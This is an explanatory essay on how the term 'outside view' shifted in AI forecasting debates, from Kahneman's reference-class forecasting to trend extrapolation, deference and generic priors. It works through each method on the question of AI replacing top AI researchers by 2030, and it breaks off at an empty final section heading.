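# The different meanings of "outside view" in arguments about AI

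## What "outside view" first meant and how it entered arguments about AI

In the psychology of forecasting, "outside view" originally meant a forecast based on the statistics of similar past cases, setting aside the details of the case at hand. The inside view is a forecast based on those details, such as the plan, the likely obstacles and the expected sequence of steps. A homeowner who expects a new kitchen in six weeks, because the cabinets arrive in week two and the fitter needs a month, is taking the inside view. She would take the outside view by asking how long her neighbours' kitchens took, which would probably give her a longer and more accurate estimate.

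People who argue about AI took up the term in the 2000s, in disputes over whether machines might one day match human intelligence and what would happen if they did. Its meaning has since expanded beyond counting past cases. Some writers use it for extending a trend into the future. Others use it for trusting experts over one's own reading of the arguments, or for giving a claim less credence because it sounds like science fiction. People disagree about whether these uses belong under one name, and the disagreement is about more than wording. The outside view owes much of its good reputation to research on ordinary tasks, such as students' homework, and people who invoke it about AI are usually relying on that reputation.

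### The curriculum team

The founding example is an embarrassing story that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman told about himself. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a high-school curriculum on judgment and decision making for Israel's Ministry of Education. The team included Seymour Fox, dean of the Hebrew University's School of Education and an expert in curriculum development. Kahneman recalls in *Beware the 'inside view'* that after meeting every Friday afternoon for about a year, the team had a detailed syllabus, a couple of chapters and a few trial lessons.

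At a meeting in 1976, Kahneman asked everyone to write down how many months they needed to finish a draft for the ministry. According to *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo 1993), the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked Fox to think of other teams that had tried to build a curriculum from nothing, and to say how long they had taken from a comparable stage. Fox, visibly uncomfortable, answered that about 40% of them had given up, and that he could not think of any that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. When asked whether this team had some advantage over the others, Fox said no, and that if anything it was slightly below average in resources and potential.

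The team carried on regardless, and finished about eight years later.

Fox already knew the relevant statistics when the group wrote down its estimates, yet no estimate was above 30 months. Nobody used what he knew until Kahneman asked a different question. The evidence was thin, perhaps a handful of cases that Fox could recall on the spot, but it was still more accurate than the considered judgment of everyone present, including Fox's own.

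According to Kahneman and Lovallo, people form an inside view by concentrating on the case at hand, thinking through the plan and its obstacles, constructing scenarios of future progress, and "extrapolating current trends". People taking the outside view essentially ignore those details and use "the statistics of a class of cases chosen to be similar in relevant respects". This class is called the reference class, and the base rate is how often an outcome occurred in it. For Fox's curriculum teams, for example, the base rate of giving up was 40%. Reference class forecasting means choosing a class, counting outcomes in it, and using the result as the forecast or its starting point.

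The forecaster then compares the present case with the other members of the class and asks where in the distribution it probably falls, a step people often forget. A later set of instructions by the same two psychologists, which Jason Collins quotes in *The outside view*, also includes this step and describes choosing a reference class as "both art and science". Fox made this comparison when he said the team was slightly below average, which is presumably why Kahneman and Lovallo summed up his forecast as an even chance of failure, a bit worse than 40%. So the forecaster does use some details of the case, but only after counting how the other cases turned out.

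They wrote that if people apply both views with equal intelligence and skill, the outside view is much more likely to give a realistic estimate. They also stated its main weakness, which is that it does well with common events but will miss extreme and exceptional ones. That weakness matters little for a curriculum, but it matters a good deal for AI, where the argument is often about whether something exceptional is coming.

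### What the experiments found

The team's mistake is called the planning fallacy, a term Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky introduced in 1979. It means being confident that one's own project will go to plan while knowing that most similar projects have run late. The standard experimental work, *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994), supports the idea of an outside view with some awkward qualifications.

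Their first study followed 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo who were finishing an honours thesis. An interviewer phoned each student and asked for three submission dates: a best estimate, one assuming everything went as well as it possibly could, and one assuming everything went as badly as it possibly could. The students' best estimates averaged 33.9 days, but they took an average of 55.5 days. Fewer than a third finished by their best estimate, and only about half finished by their worst-case date. The averages understate the delay a little because they leave out four students who had still not submitted two semesters later.

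Although the students misjudged how long their theses would take overall, their forecasts were still informative about which theses would take longer than others. The correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.77.

The fourth study tested whether people could fix this by looking at their own record. Its 123 undergraduates had one or two weeks to complete a computer tutorial lasting about an hour. A control group predicted when they would finish. A second group first recalled how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments. A third group did that too, then connected those memories to the tutorial by working out when they would finish if they behaved as usual and writing a plausible story in which that happened.

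| Group | Predicted days | Actual days | Average size of error, in days | Finished by predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 | 29.3% |
| Recalled past assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 38.1% |
| Recalled and connected them | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 | 60.0% |

Remembering the past had almost no effect by itself. Connecting it to the task removed the optimism, so the third group's forecasts were as likely to be too long as too short, but they were just as far off on average.

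Using only the outside view would not have made the students' predictions accurate either. They remembered typically finishing about a day before a deadline. If they had just predicted the same again, they would have said roughly day 6 for the one-week deadline and day 13 for the two-week one. They actually finished, on average, after 4.3 and 9.1 days. Buehler and colleagues say such forecasts would have been far too pessimistic. In their fifth study, other people predicted when these students would finish, made more use of the students' past record, and overestimated how long they would take.

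None of this overturns the basic finding that people are too optimistic about their own plans and neglect their own history. One reason seems to be that they explain each past failure away. Students who finished late rated the cause as more temporary, and more specific to that one assignment, than students who finished on time. But it takes further argument to get from "people neglect base rates" to "use the base rate and nothing else", and popular accounts of the research tended to leave that argument out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who later became the sharpest critic of outside views about AI, gave the advice in nearly its strongest form in *Planning Fallacy*, a blog post that cites the 1994 paper. He wrote that if a task is broadly similar to a class of earlier projects, planners should ask how long those took and ignore everything special about the new one. He warned that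 the answer would sound hideously long, but told readers that it was true and that they should "deal with it".

### From homework to the future of technology

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, did the most to bring the term into arguments about AI. An early example is *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a message to a futurist mailing list in which Hanson (2005) passed on a summary of the psychology and applied it to forecasts of technology. He asked whether people overestimate technical change because they imagine the particular process that will produce an innovation instead of looking at how long similar innovations took. This keeps the term's original sense, since the reference class would be past innovations and somebody could in principle count the years each one took.

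Two years later, Hanson was already using the term more loosely. His *Beware the Inside View* (2007), now in the collection *Our Thinking*, begins with a 1,500-piece jigsaw puzzle. Several times he felt sure he had tried every possible piece in some gap, and was tempted to conclude that many pieces were missing or that some came from another puzzle. He rejected that conclusion because so many missing or extra pieces seemed unlikely. In the end, one piece was missing. Hanson said he had let an outside view overrule an inside view, and suggested that most, perhaps all, ways of overcoming bias work like this.

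The example shows good sense, but it has no clear reference class, since he does not report counting how many jigsaws are incomplete. He used a generic prior, a probability assigned from a general rule or a hunch before looking at the particulars. The post then quotes Kahneman and Lovallo's definition at length, including the part that classes trend extrapolation as inside view, but uses "outside view" for something the definition does not quite describe.

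### Hanson's next growth mode

In June 2008 Hanson applied the outside view to what futurists call the singularity. He used the word for any sudden, lasting jump in the rate of growth, and argued that a few had already happened. Yudkowsky mostly used it for an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster. Yudkowsky's *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010) gives the figures behind Hanson's projection. The last column below shows each doubling time divided by the next, using 15 years for industry.

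| What was growing | Start | Time to double | Speed-up over the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 550 million BC | 34 million years | – |
| Human hunters | 2 million BC | 230,000 years | about 150 times |
| Farmers | 4700 BC | 860 years | about 270 times |
| Industrial economy | about 1730 | 58 years at first, about 15 now | about 57 times |

If another jump of this kind came, Hanson projected, the world economy would double every one to two weeks.

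These inputs don't quite produce a doubling time of two weeks. Fifteen years divided by 57 is about three months, and divided by 270 it is about three weeks. To get two weeks, the next jump would have to be nearly 400-fold, larger than any in the table, or the present doubling time would have to be shorter than 15 years. Hanson's longer article of the same month, *Economics Of The Singularity* in IEEE Spectrum, has the same mismatch, giving a range of a week to a month from speed-ups of between 60 and 250 times. This may matter little, since an economy that doubled every three months would still be astonishing, but it shows that the past cases support the famous two-week figure only loosely.

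The date of the jump is even less certain. In the article, Hanson counts nine doublings in the hunting era, seven in the farming era, and ten so far in the industrial era. On that pattern, the next transition is already overdue. If the industrial era instead lasts 16 doublings, as the era of brain growth did, the forecast becomes "by around 2075". Hanson acknowledged that it would be foolish to expect confidently that all the patterns will continue, but he wrote that it would also be pretty foolish to ignore them.

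Hanson's argument is clearly an outside view in one way: he takes a class of similar events, the transitions between growth modes, looks at how large they were, and treats the next one as another member. The class has three or four members, depending on whether one counts the arrival of animal brains as a transition, but the table has four modes and so gives only three speed-ups to measure. Fox may not have had many more cases in mind, but his were separate teams, each of which had finished or failed. Hanson's cases are successive stages of a single history, and what doubles changes from brains to population to economic output.

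The projection is also a trend extrapolation. It takes a series of growth rates, each some multiple of the last, and extends the series by one step. Kahneman and Lovallo had listed extrapolating trends as one feature of the inside view. The most influential early "outside view" of AI therefore has features of both the inside and the outside view in their original senses.

Calling the forecast an "outside view" also affected how people argued about it. Hanson wrote that people still prefer inside views after hearing that outside views do better, partly because inside views let them show off what they know, and that readers should "expect to hear excuses" for why the next singularity would be an exception. Yudkowsky, who expected an intelligence explosion because of how self-improving AI would work internally, took this as an attempt to close the discussion. Hanson thought the charge was unfair,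 with some reason. He had engaged with Yudkowsky's arguments well beyond offering one projection, and his article also takes what anyone would call an inside view when it proposes a mechanism, the copying of human brains into software, and works through how cheap artificial workers would affect wages and growth.

On 22 June 2008, in *Are Meta Views Outside Views?*, Hanson applied the term to the choice between inside and outside views. He admitted that it was not clear to him that anyone knew much about which topics favour which view. He then argued that a person who rejects an outside view because inside views do better on some kind of problem is relying on a comparison with other problems of that kind, which is an outside view about views. This argument has some merit, but the "similar cases" are now earlier choices between methods of reasoning, and it is hard to see who had kept a record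 of those.

### taw's two posts

The use of the term next shifted on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI. A pseudonymous member called taw opened *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting* (2009) with Hanson's point that mainstream scientists are usually right in disputes with contrarians. From this, taw concluded that there is usually no need to go into the details of a dispute, because knowing which side is mainstream is enough to know, with high probability, who is right. In the post, taw called this a type of thinking related to reference class forecasting. The reference class is past disputes between mainstream and contrarian scientists, and the base rate is how often the mainstream won.

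This makes deference, or adopting other people's opinions in place of one's own reading of the arguments, part of the method. The link is partly reasonable, since a good track record is a good reason to defer. But the curriculum story shows that deference and the outside view can give very different answers. Kahneman asked Fox about the history of other teams, and Fox's information was right. If Kahneman had instead deferred to the forecast for their own project that Fox wrote on his slip, he would have wrongly expected to finish in two and a half years at the latest.

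taw saw a different problem, and most of the post is about it. Take climate science. In the class "mainstream science", its findings deserve great confidence. Put it among "highly politicized science" and, on taw's reckoning, the chance that it is completely wrong rises by orders of magnitude. Put it with "science-y Doomsday predictors", alongside past warnings of overpopulation and peak oil, and it is almost certainly wrong. taw's own solution was to split the question, using the second class for the effect on the climate and the third for the effect on human welfare, but he could find no clear rule for choosing among them. The method seemed safe only where people agree on the classes in advance, as they can when forecasting the cost of public projects.

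That is a serious objection, and it came from someone who liked the method. People kept using Yudkowsky's name for such disputes, "reference class tennis". A less noticed problem is that taw gives no counts. Taw's phrases "usually right", "orders of magnitude" and "not a single one" are impressions of a record, and several readers disputed the examples. Reference class forecasting normally begins by collecting and coding past cases. One reader suggested doing this for scientific controversies, coding each for these features to see which rule of thumb the data supported.

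In January 2010 taw applied the method to AI. He argued that belief in the singularity belongs to the class of beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil, and that such beliefs have a success rate of 0%. He concluded that people should give the singularity a very low probability, however good the detailed arguments for it might seem.

The figure looks like a base rate, but nobody had listed the members of the class, and the zero depends heavily on which cases are included. Someone who predicted in 1750 that machines would remake the world within a century or so, for example, would have been right. Even a true count of zero would not justify giving the next prophecy no chance of success. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard correction, puts the chance of success after *n* straight failures at 1/(*n* + 2), assuming that we know nothing about the success rate beforehand and treat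 the cases as alike. After a hundred failed prophecies, the next would have about a 1% chance, which is small, but not obviously small enough to ignore for an event this large. Much of the argument's persuasive force seems to come instead from the resemblance between talk of superhuman machines and talk of the Second Coming. Discounting a claim because of that resemblance is an anti-weirdness heuristic. The heuristic may be sound, but Buehler and colleagues did not test whether it is.

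Hanson and taw had now both taken an outside view of the singularity. Hanson's pointed to an economy that doubles in weeks, and taw's to nothing happening. Neither had misapplied the method, because the method as they used it left the choice of class, and much else, to the person using it. A reader of taw's second post proposed that everyone drop the words "inside" and "outside" for the rest of the discussion, but people kept using them. LessWrong's wiki entry, *inside outside view*, still defines an outside view as an estimate from a class of roughly similar previous cases, but adds that the possible meaning "has expanded beyond that". By 2010 the term already covered a growth trend, a rule for trusting scientists and a suspicion of prophets.

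## Four kinds of reasoning that now share the name

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, noticed that people, himself included, were doing very different things in the name of the outside view. In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), he tried to record these uses, drawing up two lists from what he called a fuzzy memory of hundreds of conversations with dozens of people.

| What people called "outside view" | What people called "inside view" |
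|---|---|
| Reference class forecasting | A model of how the parts of the problem work |
| Trend extrapolation | Trend extrapolation, plus an argument for choosing that trend |
| Deference to many people (surveys, markets, conventional wisdom) | Deference to a few trusted people |
| Combining several methods, with weights set by intuition | Any model at all |
| Correcting for a bias in oneself or others | Intuition from imagining the case in detail |
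| The anti-weirdness heuristic | Expertise in the subject |
| Priors, including ones from raw intuition | |
| Ajeya Cotra's timelines model | Ajeya Cotra's timelines model |

Cotra's model estimates when transformative AI will arrive by comparing the computing power it might need with that of the human brain. Kokotajlo could see why the model was on both the inside-view and outside-view lists. It looks like an inside view compared with simply extending the graph of world economic output, and like an outside view compared with taking the word of Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Trend extrapolation is also on both lists, but this is more awkward, because extending a graph apparently stops counting as an outside view when the forecaster explains why it is the right graph.

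Kokotajlo's feeling was that only about 20% of uses of the term still involved reference classes. That is an impression from one social circle, and he did not present it as a count. But other pages written for the same readers show a similar spread. The discussion site for the effective altruism movement has a topic page, EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view*, with three contrasts that people use the two terms for:

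- predicting from the details of a problem, or from how similar past situations turned out;
- relying on one's own reasoning alone, or also allowing for the fact that other people have reached different views;
- looking at a problem in the first person, or in the third.

The page illustrates the third-person perspective with an example that has no obvious connection to forecasting. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander asked whether it is better to explain depressed patients' behaviour by brain chemistry than by rational choice.

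*Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments*, a catalogue of reasons not to worry about superintelligent AI, uses the label "Outside view" for arguments with two different conclusions. Under a heading with that name, it lists reasons to think superintelligence isn't coming: the failure of most past predictions of tremendous change, market prices that do not seem to anticipate superintelligence, the "weird" and fictional feel of the idea, and the ulterior motives of people who promote it. It later gives the same label to the argument that we'll manage when superintelligence does come, because human ingenuity often solves technical problems that sounded impossible.

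Some of these items do not produce a forecast by themselves. Combining methods and correcting for bias both need existing forecasts, and the anti-weirdness heuristic is usually a prior based on how a claim sounds. That leaves four ways to produce a forecast.

| Kind | Procedure | What the forecaster samples | What has to be true | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference class forecasting | Choose a class of past cases, count outcomes, use the frequency | Events | The present case is like a random draw from the class | Several classes fit, with different base rates, or the best-fitting class has hardly any members |
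| Trend extrapolation | Fit a curve to a measured series and extend it | One time series | The causes behind the series go on working as before | The causes change, or the series measures something other than the event in question |
| Deference | Choose some people or a market, find out what they think, and adopt it | Believers | They are better placed to judge, and do not all make the same mistake | They share a bias or a single source of evidence, or they answered too long ago |
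| Generic prior | Take a probability from a general rule or a hunch | Nothing, or only the time that has passed without the event | Nothing else known about the case matters much | Arbitrary choices in the rule decide the answer |

Applying all four kinds of reasoning to one question shows how much the choice between them matters. The question is whether AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will exist by the end of 2030, about four years from December 2026.

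### Counting similar cases

Reference class forecasting needs a class of past events. Tom Davidson looked for such classes in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), written for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. He asked when somebody would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. That is harder than replacing AI researchers, so his numbers may be a little low for the question here.

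He used four classes to estimate how likely a project like AGI is to succeed in its first year of serious effort.

| Reference class | Chance in the first year | How informative Davidson found it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1 in 3,000; conservative estimate 1 in 300, optimistic 1 in 50 | Most |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1 in 130 | Somewhat |
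| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1 in 100, perhaps below 1 in 300 | Weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 | Least |

The conjectures have the best data. The research group AI Impacts looked at how long mathematicians took to settle notable conjectures, without deliberately picking hard ones, and found that an open conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled in the next year of work. If replacing the best AI researchers belongs in the same class as settling these conjectures, the chance of it happening within four years is 1 − (169/170)⁴, or about 2.3%.

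Davidson doubted that AGI was like a draw from that class, so he called the class the least informative of the four. He thought the class of ambitious technologies was much more relevant, but it had only 11 examples. All of them were successes, so the list leaves out fields that tried and failed, a bias he attempted to allow for. The class of transformative developments is even smaller. He assumed it had two members and thought that possibly neither was comparable with AGI. None of these classes is both very similar to AI and large enough to provide decent data. The curriculum team of the 1970s did not have this problem, because Seymour Fox could think of other teams doing almost exactly the same job.

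A base rate is also easy to misapply. The 11 technologies had a median completion time of 75 years, and AI researchers usually date the founding of their field to a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. Somebody forecasting in 1956 could have used that median to give AI a roughly even chance of success by the end of 2030. Giving the same forecast today would ignore the 70 years that have passed without success. The relevant figure now is the chance of success in the next four years, which is about 3% under the assumptions that Davidson favours, discussed below. It would be higher if completion times clustered tightly around 75 years, but 11 cases are too few to tell whether they do.

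### Extending a line

The best-known trend in AI comes from METR, an organisation that tests how capable AI systems are. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks the "50% time horizon", the length of task that a model is predicted to complete half the time. Length is measured by how long the task takes a human expert, not how long the model runs. A model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that takes an expert two hours. To estimate the horizon, METR times skilled people on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve to the model's successes and failures.

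If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, a forecaster can work out when it will reach any given length:

time to threshold = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ current horizon)

A cautious figure for the current time horizon is 16 hours. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons longer than that. METR found in its first paper, in 2025, that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months.

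Nobody knows what horizon an AI would need to replace the best AI researchers, so the table uses three possible values, assuming a working year of 2,000 hours and a start date of May 2026.

| Target horizon | Doublings needed | Date if doubling takes 4 months | Date if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work (167 hours) | 3.4 | June 2027 | April 2028 |
| One year of work (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | September 2028 | June 2030 |
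| Ten years of work (20,000 hours) | 10.3 | October 2029 | May 2032 |

Five of the six dates fall before the end of 2030. To turn them into a probability, a forecaster has to decide how much to doubt each input, but the trend clearly points towards yes.

Errors in the current horizon or the target have a limited effect on the formula's result, because it takes the logarithm of their ratio. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that one plausible kind of error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is only 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the faster rate. In the same check, the doubling time changed by less than 10%.

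The doubling time matters more, since any error in it stretches or shrinks the whole forecast, and it depends heavily on which period one uses. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 135 days for 2025 so far, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days for the longer record. Doublings also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were nearly equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold rises. Including the easier range in the average probably makes long-run progress look somewhat faster than it was.

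The weakest step in the argument is from the graph to the question, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria that a computer can check, and much of a researcher's work isn't like that. METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended work. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff did not find a single AI-designed evaluation useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

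Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as those OpenAI sees in its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Dividing the 16 hours by 33 adds five doublings, which moves the September 2028 date in the table to about May 2030 and the June 2030 date to 2033. So even a 33-fold error is not enough to reject the trend. Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. If this finding holds up, it is a more serious problem for the trend, because the doubling time is then wrong for the kind of work that matters, and correcting the starting point will not fix that.

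### When the causes change

Yudkowsky objects to extrapolating a trend past a change in what produces it. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he recalls asking the futurist Ray Kurzweil about his graph of Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power. The graph showed a $1,000 computer matching a human brain and later reaching a billion times a brain's power, all on the same smooth curve. Yudkowsky asked whether it made sense to extend a trend that humans had produced past the arrival of minds with a billion times as much computing power. Kurzweil replied that superintelligent machines were exactly what would keep Moore's law going.

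Yudkowsky thought this had the causes backwards. Chips do not improve because the Earth has gone round the Sun one and a half times. They improve because engineers spend that time thinking, building tools and running experiments, so faster engineers should produce faster progress. He gave a deliberately naive version of the calculation. Say computing speed doubles every 18 months with human researchers. Now put the researchers on the computers. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the next takes 9 months, the one after that 4.5, and the total for infinitely many doublings is

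18 + 9 + 4.5 + … = 36 months.

He did not believe that answer, because physical limits would intervene long before that point, and experiments and factories do not speed up just because thinking does. He claimed only that the old curve should become roughly a lower bound. A mind running at a million times human speed would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds, and it would be odd if its next generation of chips still took 18 months.

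He compared this to the Lucas critique in economics. Economists had observed that unemployment was lower when inflation was higher, a relationship known as the Phillips curve. The relationship held while the US Federal Reserve was trying to restrain inflation. When the Fed instead accepted more inflation in the hope of reducing unemployment, employers and workers came to expect inflation and the curve shifted. In 1976 Robert Lucas drew the general lesson that a regularity may not survive a change in the behaviour that produced it, and that economists should model what people want and what constrains them.

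Yudkowsky himself gives a decent reply. Anyone can count the transistors on a chip, but nobody has measured "the difficulty of chip design" or "accumulated knowledge", and someone who may invent unmeasured causes can get almost any curve out of them. Hanson similarly complained in their debate that new theories are far too easy to make up and should work on familiar problems before anyone relies on them for remote ones. The disagreement is over whether it is worse to extend a well-measured trend too far or to trust a mechanism that nobody has tested. The answer depends partly on how far ahead the forecast goes. In 2008, Yudkowsky was content to let people extend Moore's law to 2015, since the causes behind it were unlikely to change by then.

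The way AI research is done is now changing. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the assessment concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Humans did nearly all the research behind the seven-month doubling time, but AI will do a growing share of the work behind the next few doublings.

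A changed cause can also bend a trend downwards. *METR Time Horizons*, written early in 2026 when the horizon seemed to be growing tenfold a year, expected growth to slow again that year or the next. It argued that companies had been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success, and could not keep up that pace once it made up a sizeable fraction of their computing budgets. Yudkowsky's objection shows where to distrust a trend line, but to know which way the line will bend, a forecaster needs an account of the causes, which means taking an inside view.

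### Asking other people

When a forecaster defers to other people's beliefs, the forecast depends mainly on whose beliefs they sample. Using market prices counts as deferring too, since prices pool the bets of many people.

*Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* cites a 2022 poll of 97 AI researchers in which 22% said AGI would never happen and another 34% said it would not happen within 50 years. The poll is far too old to use as a forecast, but it still shows what deferring to experts can imply. Somebody who deferred to the majority of those researchers would have expected no AGI before 2072, and so probably no replacement for AI researchers by 2030. The same page cites a poll of the British public in which only 27% thought human-level intelligence would never arrive or would arrive after 2050. The questions are too different for a close comparison, but deferring to the public would have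 given an answer more open to human-level AI arriving within decades than deferring to the experts.

The AI Futures Project is the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts when a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will arrive. This is defined as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only its AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI, which is almost exactly the question here. All six authors, including Kokotajlo, think it will likely arrive during 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Deferring to them therefore means putting the chance by the end of 2030 well above 50%. In August, the most bullish of the six had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029.

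Kokotajlo lists deferring to a survey as an outside view and deferring to six forecasters as an inside view. The procedure is the same in both cases, and it is unclear how many people one must trust before it counts as an outside view.

Deferring to experts also means relying on whatever reasoning they used. Several of the group's methods are trend extrapolations. Extending recent gains in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments, gives a date before the end of 2027, and extending workers' own reports of how much AI speeds them up gives mid-2028. Another method is a detailed model of how automation feeds back into progress. The group's main reason for changing their minds was METR's assessment of Anthropic, so they were partly deferring as well. METR's readers have little choice but to defer, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative,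 and METR describes much of that evidence as open to several interpretations. Six people who agree after reading the same report may well be right, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because they didn't reach it independently.

Whether and how far to defer at all is a separate dispute, over epistemic modesty, with a literature of its own.

### Starting from a rule

The last kind of reasoning asks for no similar cases, no graph and no experts. The usual rule is Laplace's rule of succession, which section 1 applied to failed prophecies. It assumes that each year has the same unknown chance *p* of success and that, before anyone started, every value of *p* from 0 to 1 was equally likely. The chance of *n* failures in a row is then the average of (1 − *p*)ⁿ over all those values, which is 1/(*n* + 1). The chance of *n* + *k* failures in a row is 1/(*n* + *k* + 1). Dividing the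 second by the first gives the chance that *n* failures are followed by *k* more, and subtracting that from 1 gives the chance of at least one success in the next *k* years:

*k* / (*n* + *k* + 1)

With 70 years without success since 1956 and four years to go, the probability is 4/75, or about 5%. But someone could reasonably start counting in 2012, when neural networks began to dominate AI research after a striking win in an image-recognition contest. That gives 14 years without success and a probability of 4/19, or about 21%.

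Davidson discusses several other starting points, and putting them through the same formula gives a wide range.

| Start counting from | Reason | Chance by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Neural networks take off | 21% |
| 2000 | Computing power comparable with a brain becomes affordable | 13% |
| 1956 | The Dartmouth workshop | 5% |
| 1945 | First digital computer | 5% |
| 1650 | Philosophers try to represent reasoning as symbols | 1% |
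| 5000 BC | People have always tried to automate work | 0.06% |

The bottom row is silly because, as Davidson explains, the world changes much faster now than it did in antiquity, so an ancient year should not count as a full attempt. He weights each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, which reduces the nearly 7,000 years before 1956 to the equivalent of 139 to 220 modern years. That raises the answer from 0.06% to between 1% and 2%. This repair is sensible, but it relies on facts about history that the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

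A worse problem is that Laplace's rule gives success a 50% chance before the first attempt, so in 1956 it would have given AGI a 50% chance within a year and a 91% chance within ten. These figures also depend on the arbitrary choice to count each year as one attempt. The ten-year chance falls to 83% if an attempt lasts two years, and rises to 99% if it lasts a month. After 70 years of failures, the choice of unit hardly matters. But since the rule would have given AGI such high chances in 1956, there is no special reason to trust its forecasts for 2030.

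There are other generic priors besides Laplace's rule. In the discussion of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, one commenter argued that more people become interested in when AI will arrive as it gets closer, so a random person with that interest probably lives near the end of the wait. If the number of interested people grows exponentially, the typical one lives one doubling before AI arrives. This argument uses no facts about AI research, and it gives an earlier date than Laplace's rule starting from 1956, at least if the number is doubling quickly. When two such rules disagree, it's hard to see how to choose between them without using the particulars that both leave out.

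### Why Davidson's priors belong to two kinds

Davidson's own method repairs Laplace's rule with reference classes. One way to understand the rule is that the forecaster starts out as if having already seen two imaginary attempts, one success and one failure. Davidson keeps the one imaginary success but adds more imaginary failures, so that the chance of success on the first attempt is 1/*N* instead of 1/2. The formula becomes

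*k* / (*N* + *n* + *k* − 1)

and setting *N* to 2 gives Laplace's rule again. The years of failure, *n*, come from AI's own history. *N* comes from the reference classes, and Davidson's preferred range for it is 100 to 1,000, with a best guess of about 300. Applied to the question here, with 70 failed years and four to go, his method gives these answers:

| First-year chance of success | Chance by the end of 2030 |
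|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 5.3% |
| 1 in 50 | 3.3% |
| 1 in 100 | 2.3% |
| 1 in 300 | 1.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.4% |

The reference classes lower the estimate by a factor of about five at Davidson's best guess, and they make it nearly independent of the starting date. With *N* at 300, counting from 2012 instead of 1956 changes the estimate from 1.1% to 1.3%, whereas under Laplace's rule it changed from 5% to 21%. A forecaster who already expected a long project learns little from a few decades of failure, so the exact number of decades matters less.

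But the classes do not supply a frequency that can be used directly, as Fox's 40% was. Davidson calls all four of his arguments from them fairly weak, says his exact figures should not be taken seriously, and combined them by judgment. Much of the structure is still a generic prior. One critic, commenting on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, thought the structure useless because there was never a clear-cut "first trial" of building AGI whose probability would mean something. Davidson responds that the trials need not be literally real. He compared his model with others in which researchers must complete a series of steps, and after a few decades the yearly chances agreed to within a factor of two. This comparison addresses the worry about the model's shape better than the worry about *N*, which he agrees is the most important input and the hardest to determine.

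His full report goes beyond both kinds. It lets an attempt be either a calendar year or a given percentage increase in total researcher-years spent on AI or in the computing power behind the largest AI systems. In 2021 he extrapolated from trends that both would grow rapidly, so many more attempts would fit into the coming years. In his central case, this raised the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8% when attempts were defined by researcher-years, and to 15% when they were defined by computing power. After weighting the different versions by intuition, he arrived at about 8% by 2036 and found anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

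Davidson describes his whole approach as an "outside view", citing Kahneman. Issawiki's *Reference class forecasting on human achievements argument for AI timelines* classifies it as reference class forecasting, and Kokotajlo uses it as his example of people who turn out to have a reference class, "complete with a dataset", when he asks what they mean by the term. These descriptions have some basis, because Davidson did collect cases, and they changed his answer. But his 8% is not a base rate, because no class of past projects succeeded 8% of the time.

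### Four answers to one question

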